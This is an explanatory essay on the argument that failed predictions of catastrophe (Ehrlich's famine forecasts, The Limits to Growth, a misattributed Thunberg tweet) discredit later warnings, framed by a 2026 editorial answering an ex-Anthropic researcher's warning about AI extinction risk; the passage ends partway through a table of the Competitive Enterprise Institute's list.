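# Failed predictions of catastrophe as an argument against later warnings

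## What is the argument from failed predictions?

The argument from failed predictions is the claim that a new warning of catastrophe deserves less belief, or none, because earlier warnings did not come true. Writers have used it against forecasts of famine, oil and mineral depletion, climate disaster and, most recently, catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI). It usually takes the form of a list of a few old predictions, each with a name and a date, followed by the new warning. Discussions of such lists tend to mix the question of whether failed warnings make people stop listening, which is about behavior, with the question of whether people should stop listening, which is about evidence.

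### An editorial and its three quotations

*The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), an editorial published on September 11 by the American opinion site Issues & Insights, is a compact example of the argument. Three days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had announced on X that he was leaving the AI company Anthropic, and said that neither Anthropic nor his previous employer, OpenAI, was acting responsibly. His post had drawn more than 150 million views by September 10, according to Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026).

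The editorial board opened its reply with three quotations: Coxon on AI (2026), the climate activist Greta Thunberg on fossil fuels (2018) and the biologist Paul Ehrlich on famine (1970). It then cited President Jimmy Carter's 1977 remark that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the next decade, and replied that proven reserves in the United States alone have grown by 28 percent since. The board wrote that the mass starvation Ehrlich predicted "never happened" and that the problem today is obesity.

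The lines attributed to Coxon and Thunberg both differ from what they posted. The board has Coxon saying that "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade." Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could" do so. The shortened version drops the attribution and changes "could" to "can," which turns a report of what AI's builders believe into a flat statement about the technology. The board did quote his sentence correctly a few lines further down, and the short version is not far from Coxon's own opinion, since he added that "no other human activity poses this level of danger."

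The hedge still matters to anyone judging his prediction later, because everyone being alive in 2031 would not by itself show that AI could not have killed them. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reported that Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, backed the post and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent. Such a forecast can leave a chance of nearly 90 percent that AI does not cause extinction in that time.

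More is missing from Thunberg's line. Her tweet of June 21, 2018 began "A top climate scientist is warning that," and the board left those words out. She did not write the rest of the sentence either. In *Greta Thunberg didn't predict the world would end in June 2023*, the British fact-checkers at Full Fact traced it to the first paragraph of an article on Grit Post, a small American site that has since closed. The article was about a speech by James Anderson, an atmospheric chemist at Harvard. Thunberg was 15 at the time, as EDMO BELUX, a Belgian and Luxembourgish fact-checking hub, noted, and she began the school strike that made her famous two months later.

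Anderson told the Associated Press in 2023 that the claim was "a total distortion" of what he had said or meant, according to O'Rourke (2023), in *Social media posts distort 2018 Greta Thunberg tweet*. Full Fact could find no recording or transcript of the speech, so his denial is the main evidence about whether he made the claim. Thunberg did share the sentence with her followers without qualifying it. But the 2026 editorial presents the prediction as her own, when she had copied it from a reporter who attributed it to Anderson.

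The board kept the tweet's condition, "unless we stop using fossil fuels." Critics have often read the five years that follow as the date of extinction, but grammatically they are the time allowed for stopping, and the sentence sets no date for extinction. Craig Mackinlay, then a Conservative member of the British Parliament, said in 2023 that the world was "still turning 5 years on." On the tweet's fifth anniversary, the Washington Free Beacon (2023) noted that people were still burning fossil fuels and that humanity had survived, though it also printed Anderson's denial. Some hostile lists are more careful with the wording. For example, Wrong Speak Publishing's *The World's Wrongest Man*, a mocking obituary of Ehrlich, keeps the words about the scientist.

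Ehrlich's line is given with only his name and the year, so there is no publication to check it against, but it resembles what he had already published. In *The Population Bomb* (1968) he wrote that in the 1970s and 1980s "hundreds of millions of people will starve to death," whatever crash programs anyone began. He gave dates, made the forecast himself, and ruled out any action preventing the harm. Coxon, however, described a possibility that other people believe in, and Thunberg relayed a conditional claim. When the three quotations are shortened and listed together, they look like the same sort of statement, and a reader who knows that Ehrlich's forecast failed may assume that the other two can fail in the same way.

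Ehrlich was a Stanford biologist and an authority on butterflies who became famous for that book, which forecast mass famine. He died in March 2026 at the age of 93. The Club of Rome, which often appears with him in such lists, is an international group of scientists, officials and business people. It commissioned *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a computer-based study that warned that population and industry would outgrow the planet's resources.

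### Three claims in one list

The board wrote that it would be concerned about Coxon's warning had it not heard "countless predictions" of the same sort from "experts," a word it put in quotation marks. This combines three points. "Countless predictions" is about a kind of warning, the quotation marks around "experts" are about the people who give such warnings, and the board's lack of concern is the reaction of an audience that has heard many of them. Each point can be true while the others are false, so it helps to state them separately.

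The class form of the argument is about warnings of a certain kind:

1. Nearly all past warnings that human activity would bring on a global catastrophe have proved false.
2. The new warning is of the same kind.
3. Therefore the new warning is probably false.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) contains a version of the argument from failed predictions. The essay discusses nuclear war, toxic pollution, resource depletion, overpopulation and global warming before AI, and remarks that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply." It also concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should assess apart from the trend. The essay aims to explain why such fears spread, and treats their plausibility as a separate matter.

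Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, responded to the same 10 percent estimate with different precedents, namely forecasts of war. After the First World War, a British prime minister declared that the next one would wipe out European civilization. In 1979, the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that "the world is moving ineluctably towards a third world war," by which he meant a nuclear war.

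The argument therefore depends heavily on which predictions count as "of the same kind." A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate the chances of a new one, and its base rate is how often the outcome occurred within that set. Issues & Insights placed Coxon's warning among predictions about food, fuel and climate, Palladium among fears of industrial technology, and Mueller among prophecies of war. Someone else might compare it with employees' warnings about their own employers' products. These classes may have different base rates. If, hypothetically, 2 of 50 warnings in one class and 10 of 50 in another came true, a person who knew nothing else would start from a 4 percent chance using the first class and a 20 percent chance using the second. The difference would come from the choice of class rather than from any fact about AI.

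The warner form is about people:

1. The people who give the new warning have made forecasts before, and those forecasts failed.
2. People whose forecasts have failed are poor guides to what will happen next.
3. Therefore their word is little reason to believe the new warning.

This conclusion is weaker than that of the class form. It removes the support that a person's word would have given, but leaves open whether the harm is coming, since there may be other evidence for it. The science writer Philip Ball made a similar argument a few days after the editorial, in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). He wrote that people who work in AI have been wrong in most of their predictions, and that their jobs make them less reliable as commentators, not more. Wrong Speak Publishing argued against Ehrlich by listing his failed predictions, including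 a 1971 remark that he would take even money on England not existing in the year 2000.

The warner form of the argument is weak against Coxon himself, because he forecast no famine, set no deadline for fossil fuels, and reportedly made his first post on X on September 8. The board's title, with its phrase "Doomsday Cult", treats a biologist, a schoolgirl and an AI researcher as members of one group with a shared record, so that Ehrlich's failure counts against Coxon. The board had used the label before, in Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult And Its Many, Many Failed Predictions* (2023), for politicians and scientists who had warned about the climate. A June 2023 article by Ronald Bailey in Reason, the libertarian magazine, argued against pausing AI research under a headline with the same ambiguity, "Doomsayers have a long track record of being wrong." A track record normally belongs to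 somebody in particular, but "doomsayers" can mean anyone who has ever sounded an alarm.

The audience form is about the people who hear the warning:

1. The public has heard many warnings of catastrophe that came to nothing.
2. People who have heard many such warnings stop responding to new ones.
3. Therefore the public will not respond to this one.

The argument's second premise is that earlier false alarms make people respond less to later warnings, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. The conclusion is a prediction about behavior, and it could hold even if the warning were true. The commentator Andrew Doyle wrote after Coxon's resignation that people are "so jaded" with climate activists that they will dismiss concerns about AI as hyperbole. He argued against this reaction because many of the new warnings come from researchers who have built the AI systems.

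The Indian Express' *AI can kill humanity in a decade?* expresses the same weariness but gives a different cause. It calls doomsday "passé" and places AI in line behind nuclear weapons, heat waves and rising seas, which it presents as real dangers. On this account, people shrug because they have grown used to living with risk, which can happen even if no earlier warning was false.

According to *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a report by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, a New York Times essay also listed a series of messengers starting with Thunberg and ending with Coxon, but described them as having terrified and hypnotized Americans with one panic after another, rather than having bored them. The 150 million views fit that description better than they fit indifference, although people can view something without responding to it.

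The class and warner forms bear on whether people should believe a new warning, while the audience form bears only on whether they will. It is therefore a mistake to infer that there is no danger because people have stopped listening to warnings, or to infer from a string of failed predictions that people must have stopped listening.

### False alarms and missed events

Warnings and harms can combine in four ways:

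| | Harm occurs | Harm does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Warning given | Correct warning | False alarm |
| No warning given | Missed event | Correct silence |

A false alarm is a warning of harm that then does not occur. A missed event is harm that occurs without a warning, or after people dismissed one. A correct warning that nobody heeded therefore belongs in the top row of the table when judging the warner, and in the bottom row when describing what happened to everyone else. When people act on a warning and prevent the harm, the outcome is counted as a false alarm, along with warnings that had no basis.

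Lists like the one in the editorial draw only on the false-alarm cell. Calculating a base rate for warnings of some kind also requires counting the correct warnings and dividing them by the total for the top row. People who want to raise an alarm also select their cases, but from a different cell. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed to dangers that people had minimized or ignored, from leaded petrol to the Chornobyl reactor. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, replied that history is just as full of catastrophes that failed to arrive, and named Thomas Malthus's population apocalypse and Y2K, the computer failure that many expected at the start of 2000. He also noted that Yudkowsky had once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010, but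 added that a person can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right."

Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy illustrates the same possibility. The boy twice cries "Wolf!" for his own amusement, and each time the villagers run up the hill and find nothing. When a wolf does come, he cries out again, but the villagers stay where they are and the wolf kills the sheep.

By the end of "The Boy Who Cried Wolf," the villagers have stopped responding to the boy's warnings (the audience form) and have correctly concluded that he is a liar (the warner form). Their mistake is to conclude also that there is no wolf, because the boy's lies were not evidence about how many wolves lived in the hills.

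The two errors also did the villagers very different amounts of harm, since each false alarm wasted a run up the hill and the missed wolf lost them the flock. If the run takes an hour and the flock represents a thousand hours of work, going up is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wolf is greater than one in a thousand, provided the villagers can drive the wolf off when they get there. Even if they were right to think the boy truthful only one time in twenty, they would still do better to go. In general, a response that requires resources *c* and would avert a loss of *L* is worthwhile on average if the probability of the harm is greater than *c* divided by *L*.

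That threshold depends on how much people must give up to respond, and in the disputes over famine, climate and AI, responding usually takes more than a short run. Coxon wrote that preventing a global race in AI might take "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities." If his warning is a false alarm, the losses from such a ban would include any medicines, discoveries and income that better models would have brought in the meantime.

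## What did Ehrlich and the Club of Rome predict, and what happened?

In a 1967 article for New Scientist, Ehrlich predicted that the world would undergo "vast famines" sometime between 1970 and 1985, according to Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026*. David Brower, the director of the Sierra Club, then asked him to write a book quickly, hoping to influence the 1968 presidential election. Ehrlich and his wife, Anne, drafted it in about three weeks from his lecture notes, according to Air & Space's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*. They wanted to call it *Population, Resources and Environment*, but their publisher insisted on *The Population Bomb* and left Anne's name off, according to El Español's *Adiós a Paul R. Ehrlich, el amante de las mariposas* (2026).

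### What The Population Bomb forecast

The argument was neo-Malthusian, meaning that population or consumption would outrun food and resources, as the English economist Thomas Malthus had warned in 1798. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* reprints part of the prologue to the 1968 edition, in which Ehrlich wrote that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over." He predicted that famines would kill hundreds of millions of people in the 1970s and that nothing could prevent "a substantial increase in the world death rate." The often-quoted version that adds the 1980s comes from a later printing.

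This forecast gives a number, a decade and a direction for the death rate, so it is easy to check. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, gave him credit for being so specific. Critics tend to leave off the end of the sentence about the death rate. In the fuller version that El Español translates, Ehrlich conceded that programs to grow more food could save many lives, though he did not expect them to avert a catastrophe.

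Later lists mix this forecast with two other kinds of material, the first of which is fiction. The Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn't* attributes to him the predictions that the oceans would be lifeless by 1979 and that the US population would fall to 23 million by 1999. The death of the ocean opens "Eco-Catastrophe!", a scenario Ehrlich published in the magazine Ramparts in 1969 and narrated as if looking back from the future. The population figure appears to come from a similar piece, set in the year 2000, that he wrote for The Progressive in 1970.

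*The Population Bomb* also contains scenarios involving nuclear war and plague. Ehrlich introduced them as "just possibilities, not predictions," though he added that they showed the kinds of disasters that would occur in the coming famine decades. It is therefore unfair to count him wrong because a war in one of the scenarios did not happen. But he predicted the famines themselves unconditionally in the prologue, so the disclaimer does not apply to them.

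The other predictions come from speeches and interviews, where Ehrlich often went further than he had in *The Population Bomb*. In 1970 he said that at least 100 to 200 million people a year would starve to death over the next ten years. About 45 million people were then dying each year from all causes, so he was forecasting that total deaths would at least triple. Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* quotes a remark from the same year that deaths by 1985 would bring the world's population down to an acceptable level, "like 1.5 billion people." Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms* places his line about England not existing in the year 2000 in the book, but he said it about three years after the book came out. These forecasts belong in an assessment of Ehrlich as a forecaster, but they were not in the book that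 millions of people read.

### Famine, food and death rates after 1968

The World Peace Foundation, a research organization at Tufts University, keeps a list of famines that killed at least 100,000 people. The table adds up the estimates in its *Historic Famines* (2024) and puts each famine in the decade that contains most of its years.

| Decade | Famine deaths | Deadliest famine |
|---|---|---|
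| 1970s | 3.3 million | Bangladesh, 1974 (1.5 million) |
| 1980s | 1.6 million | Ethiopia, 1983–85 (800,000) |
| 1990s | 0.9 million | North Korea, 1995–97 (330,000) |
| 2000s | 0.6 million | Eastern Congo, 1998–2007 (290,000) |
| 2010s | 1.1 million | Northeastern Nigeria, 2016–19 (340,000) |

The table leaves out the famine in Biafra, the breakaway region of Nigeria, because it was split equally between 1969 and 1970. Including its 1.75 million deaths brings the total for the 1970s and 1980s to about 6.7 million. If "hundreds of millions" means at least 200 million, the toll over the two decades was about 3 percent of the minimum Ehrlich predicted.

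Many of these estimates are poor. The World Peace Foundation's *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (2025) notes that researchers did surprisingly little work on famine deaths between the 1960s and the 1990s, above all in African countries. The list also omits smaller famines. But for famine to have killed 200 million people in the 1970s, researchers would have to have missed about 30 deaths for each one they recorded. That many deaths would have shown up in the world death rate, since 20 million more deaths a year among roughly 4 billion people would have raised it by 5 per 1,000.

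The death rate fell instead, from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023, according to Reason. The Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich's Population Bomb* gives a steeper fall, from 17 in 1960 to 7 in 2019, but 1960 is a misleading starting point because China was then in the middle of the Great Leap Forward famine. Part of that decline reflects the end of the famine, which happened before Ehrlich wrote.

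Food supply grew faster than population. Reason reports that daily calories per person have risen by more than a third since the 1960s, while the world's population grew from 3.5 billion to 8.3 billion. It also reports that the undernourished share of people in developing countries fell from 37 percent in 1969–71 to 8.2 percent in 2024. The 8.2 percent figure is actually the United Nations estimate for the whole world, including rich countries where few people go hungry, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement, though the share undoubtedly fell.

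Famines have killed far fewer people since 1970, but they have not disappeared. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* estimates that large famines killed about 130 million people between 1870 and 1970 and under 9 million between 1970 and 2022. But it also finds that the most recent five years were as deadly as the whole period from 1990 to 2000.

### Why the mass famines did not come

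Harvests kept up mainly because of the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice through Asia and Latin America from the 1960s. Traditional wheat grows tall, and when heavily fertilized it falls over under the weight of its grain. Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder working in Mexico, bred short, stiff varieties that stayed upright. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tons in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970, and Pakistan's from 4.6 million to 7.3 million. Indian farmers were already planting the new varieties when *The Population Bomb* appeared, so it is hard to argue that the book's warning led to their introduction.

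Falling birth rates mattered later. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to overpopulation* (2008) reported a drop from 6 births per mother in 1972 to about 2.9, figures that fit developing countries better than the whole world. Ehrlich attributed the decline to women's education and jobs, access to contraception and the higher cost of large families. But a fall in births takes decades to change how many people need food. The world had about 4.4 billion people in 1980, nearly a billion more than in 1968, so Ehrlich was broadly right about population growth in the decade he was forecasting but wrong about its effects.

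Ehrlich was also wrong about what causes modern famines. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) attributes most large famines of recent decades to war and the abuse of political power rather than to an overall lack of food. Bangladesh in 1974 was crowded and hungry, like the country in Ehrlich's forecast, but food available per person did not drop significantly that year. The economist Martin Ravallion argued that floods led people to expect a shortage, and that hoarding and panic buying then pushed prices beyond what poor families could pay. The World Peace Foundation also lists a cut in American food aid among the causes. The other famine of the 1970s that killed more than a million people was in Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge government starved its own population.

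### Julian Simon's mechanism and the wager

The economist Julian Simon had a general explanation of why such forecasts fail. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises. The higher price makes it worthwhile to search for new deposits, work poorer ores, recycle scrap, use less of the material in each product, and switch to substitutes. Some of these changes last after the shortage ends, so the material often ends up cheaper than before. Simon called human ingenuity "the ultimate resource" and thought that more people would mean more minds working on such problems.

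In 1980 Simon offered to bet on the future price of raw materials. Ehrlich accepted, together with the physicists John Harte and John Holdren, and they chose five metals: copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper they bought $200 worth of each, $1,000 in all. If the same quantities were worth more than $1,000 in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference. If they were worth less, Ehrlich's side would pay it.

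In October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07. This was the inflation-adjusted fall in the metals' value from $1,000, so they were then worth $423.93 in 1980 dollars, a drop of 57.6 percent. Bolt (2026), in *You Won't Believe Who a Top Science Journal Is Honoring*, puts the loss at nearly half, which is too low. An obituary on ArcaMax describes the check as the difference between the 1980 and 1990 prices and leaves out inflation. American consumer prices rose by almost 60 percent over the decade, so the metals would have sold for about $670 in 1990 dollars. Simon would also have won without the adjustment, but by a smaller margin.

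In a 1990 article for The New York Times Magazine, the journalist John Tierney reported examples of Simon's mechanism in the markets for individual metals. Nickel mines opened around the world and broke a Canadian company's hold on the market, telephone companies replaced copper wire with optical fiber and satellites, and toolmakers replaced tungsten with ceramics. Other influences included a recession in the early 1980s, which reduced demand, and the collapse in 1985 of a cartel that had been holding up the price of tin.

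Simon was also lucky with the dates of the bet. In *The Bet* (2013), the historian Paul Sabin reports that economists simulated the wager for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008, and that Ehrlich would have won 63 percent of them. Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy, who share Simon's outlook, repeated the exercise using the time an average worker had to work to buy the metals, and found that Simon would have won about 70 percent of the bets. Both findings can be correct because wages have risen faster than other prices, so metals have often become more expensive relative to other goods over a decade while becoming more affordable to workers.

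One ten-year bet on metal prices is weak evidence about whether resources are running out, and even weaker evidence about famine or the loss of species, which metal prices do not measure. According to ArcaMax, Ehrlich said he would have preferred to bet on some environmental measure. In 1995 he and the climatologist Stephen Schneider proposed a second bet on 15 trends, including global temperature and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Simon refused because he wanted to bet directly on measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy.

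### How the model behind The Limits to Growth works

Ehrlich based his forecast on his own reading of trends. *The Limits to Growth*, published four years later, presented the results of a computer model. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote the book at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their model, World3, simulates the world as a whole from 1900 to 2100 and follows five main quantities: population, industrial capital, food, pollution and nonrenewable resources. At each step, the computer calculates births, deaths, investment, resource use and so on from the current state of the simulated world, then updates the five quantities.

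Some links between these quantities speed up growth. For example, part of what factories produce goes into building more factories. Other links slow growth, and the most important concerns resources. While more than 60 percent of the original stock remains, mining and drilling take up 5 percent of industrial capital. When 40 percent remains they take up 20 percent, and when 30 percent remains they take up half. Industry then has too little capital left to replace worn-out machines. Industrial output falls, and so does food production, because farms in the model depend on industry for fertilizer and equipment. Pollution takes years to do damage, and a young population keeps growing for decades after birth rates drop, so people in the model discover the limits only after passing them.

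In the "standard run," which assumes no major change in how the world works, industrial output per person peaks early in the 21st century. Population peaks a few decades later and then falls as the death rate rises. Doubling the supply of resources delays the decline, but the extra industry produces so much pollution that a collapse follows. A run with ample resources, cleaner industry, higher crop yields and better birth control also ends in decline before 2100. Collapse does not occur in runs where policies to stop the growth of both population and capital begin in 1975. When the same policies begin in 2000, shortages return before the end of the run.

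The first conclusion of *The Limits to Growth* is that, if current trends continue, the limits to growth "will be reached sometime within the next one hundred years," or by about 2072. None of the book's main model runs shows the world collapsing by the 1980s or 1990s.

### Did it predict that gold would run out by 1981?

The best-known charge against the book is that it predicted the world would run out of gold by 1981, tin by 1987, zinc by 1990, oil by 1992 and copper by 1993. Ugo Bardi, an Italian chemist who wrote a history of the book's reception, traced this version of the charge to a 1989 Forbes article by Ronald Bailey, who later argued in Reason against pausing AI research.

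The dates come from a table in *The Limits to Growth*. The book divides the known reserves of each resource by yearly use to get the number of years they would last if use stayed constant. It then repeats the calculation with use growing at the rate at the time. If reserves would last *s* years at constant use, and use grows by a fraction *r* each year, they last ln(1 + *rs*)/*r* years. Copper reserves would have lasted 36 years at constant use, but only 21 with growth of 4.6 percent a year. Adding 21 to 1972 gives 1993.

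The table has another column, for reserves five times as large, which the list of failed dates leaves out.

| Resource | Years left at constant use | Years left with growing use | Implied date | Implied date with five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 1981 | 2001 |
| Tin | 17 | 15 | 1987 | 2033 |
| Zinc | 23 | 18 | 1990 | 2022 |
| Oil | 31 | 20 | 1992 | 2022 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 1993 | 2020 |

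*The Limits to Growth* used these numbers to illustrate how quickly exponential growth uses up resources, and said that actual availability would depend on much more complicated factors. Its model, World3, could not have produced a date for gold because it treats all nonrenewable resources as a single stock. The model's standard run also starts with enough resources to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use, a far larger supply than the table assumes.

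Bailey therefore treats an illustrative calculation as a prediction. Four of the five dates in the column with larger reserves have also passed, and the world still has gold, zinc, oil and copper, so defenders of the book who point to that column do not help it much. The main problem with the table is that "known reserves" are only the deposits that companies have found and can mine at a profit. They grow when prices rise or technology improves, as Simon said, so dividing them by yearly use does not show when a resource will run out.

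### Did it make any predictions at all?

Other defenders say that the book contains no predictions, only scenarios. Its authors did write that their graphs were "not exact predictions" of any variable in any particular year. Elsewhere in the book, though, there are statements about the future with dates attached:

- World population would be around 7 billion in another 30 years. It was about 6.1 billion in 2000.
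- On current trends, carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It reached about 370.
- There would be "a desperate land shortage before the year 2000" if population growth and the land needed per person stayed as they were. Neither did, because growth slowed and yields rose.
- With no major change in the present system, population and industrial growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest."

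The population figure was too high and the carbon dioxide figure was close. The forecast about land depended on conditions that did not hold, so events have not tested it. The last statement is the book's central claim, and the word "certainly" makes it very hard to read as a mere scenario. Its deadline is 2072, so it is too early to list *The Limits to Growth* with *The Population Bomb* as a refuted forecast, or to call it a success. Even in 2072 the claim could be difficult to settle, because it assumes "no major change" and its defenders could attribute continued growth to some change in the system.

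### Comparing the model with later data

Several researchers have checked World3 against what happened. In a 2008 article, Graham Turner of the Australian research agency CSIRO compared three of the 1972 scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000 and found that the data followed the standard run better than the runs with advanced technology or deliberate stabilization. Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison in 2021 with a later version of the model and newer data. This time the closest fits were a run with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and a run with rapid technological progress, which ends in a milder decline.

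These results support the model less than they seem to. Growth continues until about 2020 in nearly all the scenarios, so until then they resemble one another and almost any projection that extends the trends of 1970. A good match before the turning point cannot show that the collapse, which is the part people dispute, will come. Two of the five quantities are also hard to measure. Nobody knows the total stock of nonrenewable resources, and researchers have to choose a stand-in for pollution, often carbon dioxide. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to fit recent data and still got a collapse, with somewhat later peaks. Because they refitted the model, their study does not test the original 1972 projections.

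Economists and other critics objected to the model's structure from the beginning. It has no prices, so scarcity cannot set off the search for substitutes that Simon described unless the modelers add the results by hand. A University of Sussex group reported in 1973 that the collapse could be put off indefinitely if resource supply and pollution control improved by a percent or two each year. The MIT team thought that improvement could not continue forever on a finite planet. Half a century of growth is some evidence for the Sussex side, but it does not rule out the limits that the MIT team expected later in this century.

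### Coercive population policy

Governments acted on the fear of overpopulation, and some did great harm. In 1976 and 1977 the Indian government sterilized more than 8 million people, as Demsas notes, and sometimes required the operation for a ration card. This was during the Emergency, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi ruled by decree. An official inquiry later counted 1,774 deaths connected with the sterilizations. China introduced its one-child policy a few years later, and in 1983 alone its officials carried out about 20 million sterilizations, many of them forced.

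Ehrlich openly supported coercion. Reason quotes his call for population control in the United States "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail." In *The Population Bomb* he discussed a proposal to sterilize every Indian man with three or more children and wrote that the United States should have offered helicopters, vehicles and surgical instruments to help. He called it "coercion in a good cause." He also praised a plan by the brothers William and Paul Paddock to withhold food aid from countries they considered beyond saving, including India. Within about a decade India was growing enough grain to feed itself, so the plan would have abandoned people who needed help for only a few more years.

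It is less clear how much these policies owe to Ehrlich. Demsas writes that the famine he predicted never came but "the policies he advocated for did," which doesn't show that he caused them. According to *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* in Nature, his overemphasis on population growth "influenced oppressive policies." Stanford Magazine reports that his book sold 3 million copies and that he appeared on The Tonight Show about 20 times, which is good evidence of his reach in the United States. But India had run a national family planning program since 1952 and was already paying people to accept sterilization before the book came out. By the mid-1960s, American officials were pressing India to slow its population growth. Ehrlich encouraged a movement that was already powerful, and the Emergency might have brought mass sterilization without him.

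There is better evidence of the Club of Rome's influence. In *Just One Child* (2008), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh showed that Song Jian, a Chinese missile scientist, came across Club of Rome-style population modeling on a trip to Europe in 1978 and used similar methods back home to argue for limiting couples to one child. Other scholars think she gives Song too much credit, since party leaders already wanted strict limits. Most of the fall in birth rates that the policy was meant to produce came before it. Chinese women were having nearly six children on average in 1970 and fewer than three by 1978.

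### Ehrlich's defense

Ehrlich never withdrew the central argument of the book. In a 2004 interview with Grist, he said that he and Anne had "never made 'predictions,'" but the prologue contradicts this. In their 2009 article *The Population Bomb Revisited*, the couple called the scenarios their biggest tactical error, because critics kept treating them as forecasts. They acknowledged that they had underestimated how quickly the Green Revolution would spread, but argued that the book had been much too optimistic about the future because it said so little about climate change and other environmental damage.

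In the same article they suggested that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger and related disease since 1968. That number resembles the one in the forecast, but it covers four decades instead of one, and most of the deaths, many of them among small children, were from long-term malnutrition. Such deaths from poverty, however terrible, were already common before 1968. Ehrlich had predicted new famines severe enough to raise the world death rate.

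Ehrlich sounded more relaxed in a late conversation at Stanford. Stanford Woods Institute's *Paul R. Ehrlich reflects on six decades of science* quotes him saying that he would "give different emphasis to" parts of the book, and that a scientist who still believes exactly what he said 50 years earlier must be working in a dull field. His point about science is reasonable, but it avoids the question of whether he was wrong about the famines.

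### The dispute over "premature"

When Ehrlich died on March 13, 2026, The New York Times wrote that he had "faced criticism when his predictions proved premature." Critics objected to the word "premature," and the Washington Examiner replied that most of the predictions were "outright wrong." The critics have the stronger argument. "Premature" suggests that the predictions will come true later, but Ehrlich had said that the famines would come in the 1970s and that it was already too late to stop the death rate from rising. Even if hundreds of millions of people starved in the 2050s, his 1968 forecast would still be wrong.

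Ehrlich's defenders mostly preferred to talk about other things. Writing for Population Connection, a group Ehrlich helped to found, Nater (2026) complained in *The response to Paul Ehrlich's death* that the press had concentrated on the controversy at the expense of his science. Richard Heinberg, a writer on energy and resources, praised Ehrlich for seeing humanity as one species among many, subject to the same limits as the rest.

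The argument started again in November, when the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, a leading scientific journal, published a tribute to Ehrlich. Demsas reports that it gave *The Population Bomb* one paragraph, which said that critics objected to the book's tone and its "failed predictions" of global famine, with those two words in quotation marks. She also objected that it called Ehrlich a visionary without explaining that his vision had included forced sterilization. Rotter (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich, an Unapologetic, Zero Integrity, Anti-Human*, on a website known for attacking climate science, wrote that Ehrlich only needed to say, "I was wrong. Thank God I was wrong."

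Ehrlich's work on butterflies and on how species evolve together was important, and a short tribute to him can reasonably focus mostly on his biology. But the quotation marks around "failed predictions" suggest that only his critics think the predictions failed, when records of famine deaths and the world death rate clearly show that they did.

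## How have opponents of climate action used these failures?

In 1989 the journalist Ronald Bailey accused *The Limits to Growth* of predicting that gold would run out, and he went on to collect failed environmental predictions for years. In written testimony to a House subcommittee, Bailey (2004) listed his 1993 book *Eco-Scam: The False Prophets of Ecological Apocalypse* among his credentials. His 2000 article for *Reason* covered forecasts that scientists and activists made around the first Earth Day in 1970, and other writers have taken quotations from it ever since.

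The Federalist's *Seven Big Failed Environmentalist Predictions* (2015) drew on that article for a list that begins with global cooling. The piece concluded that environmentalists had "burned up their scientific credibility," which is the warner form of the argument. It also scolded Bailey for having "turned alarmist." Bailey knew the failed predictions well, but by then he accepted that global warming was a real problem.

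The Philadelphia Inquirer column *Earth Day 40 years of imminent catastrophe* (2010) ends by saying that the "doomsters" had been wrong for 40 years and "will likely be wrong again." It also warns that predictions of catastrophe can lead to regulation that suffocates innovation. Later versions of this argument have mostly continued to pair past failures with a case against government action.

### The Competitive Enterprise Institute's list

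The best-known collection is the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Wrong Again*. Myron Ebell and Steven Milloy released it in September 2019, while national leaders were in New York for Climate Week, according to The Washington Times (2019). The institute is a Washington think tank that campaigns against regulation, and Ebell had led Donald Trump's transition team for the Environmental Protection Agency. The list's 29 entries date from 1967 to 2014. Most consist of a headline and a press clipping, and many of the clippings came from the blogger Tony Heller. Ebell and Milloy wrote that none of the apocalyptic predictions "with due dates as of today" had come true.

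The list of failed predictions contained no policy proposals, but the columnist Williams (2019) soon drew on it in *Idiotic Environmental Predictions*, asking readers how many "government restrictions and taxes" they would have urged at the time to avoid the predicted calamities.

Only 16 of the 29 entries are about global warming. Seven are about global cooling, and the other six are about famine, pollution, rationing, the ozone layer and acid rain. The table shows every third entry, starting with the first, to avoid handpicking examples.

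| Entry | Who said it | Kind of statement | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famine by 1975 (1967) | Paul Ehrlich | Remark in a newspaper | Food | Failed |
| Water rationing by 1974, food rationing by 1980 (1970) | Paul Ehrlich | Remark in a newspaper | Resources | Failed |
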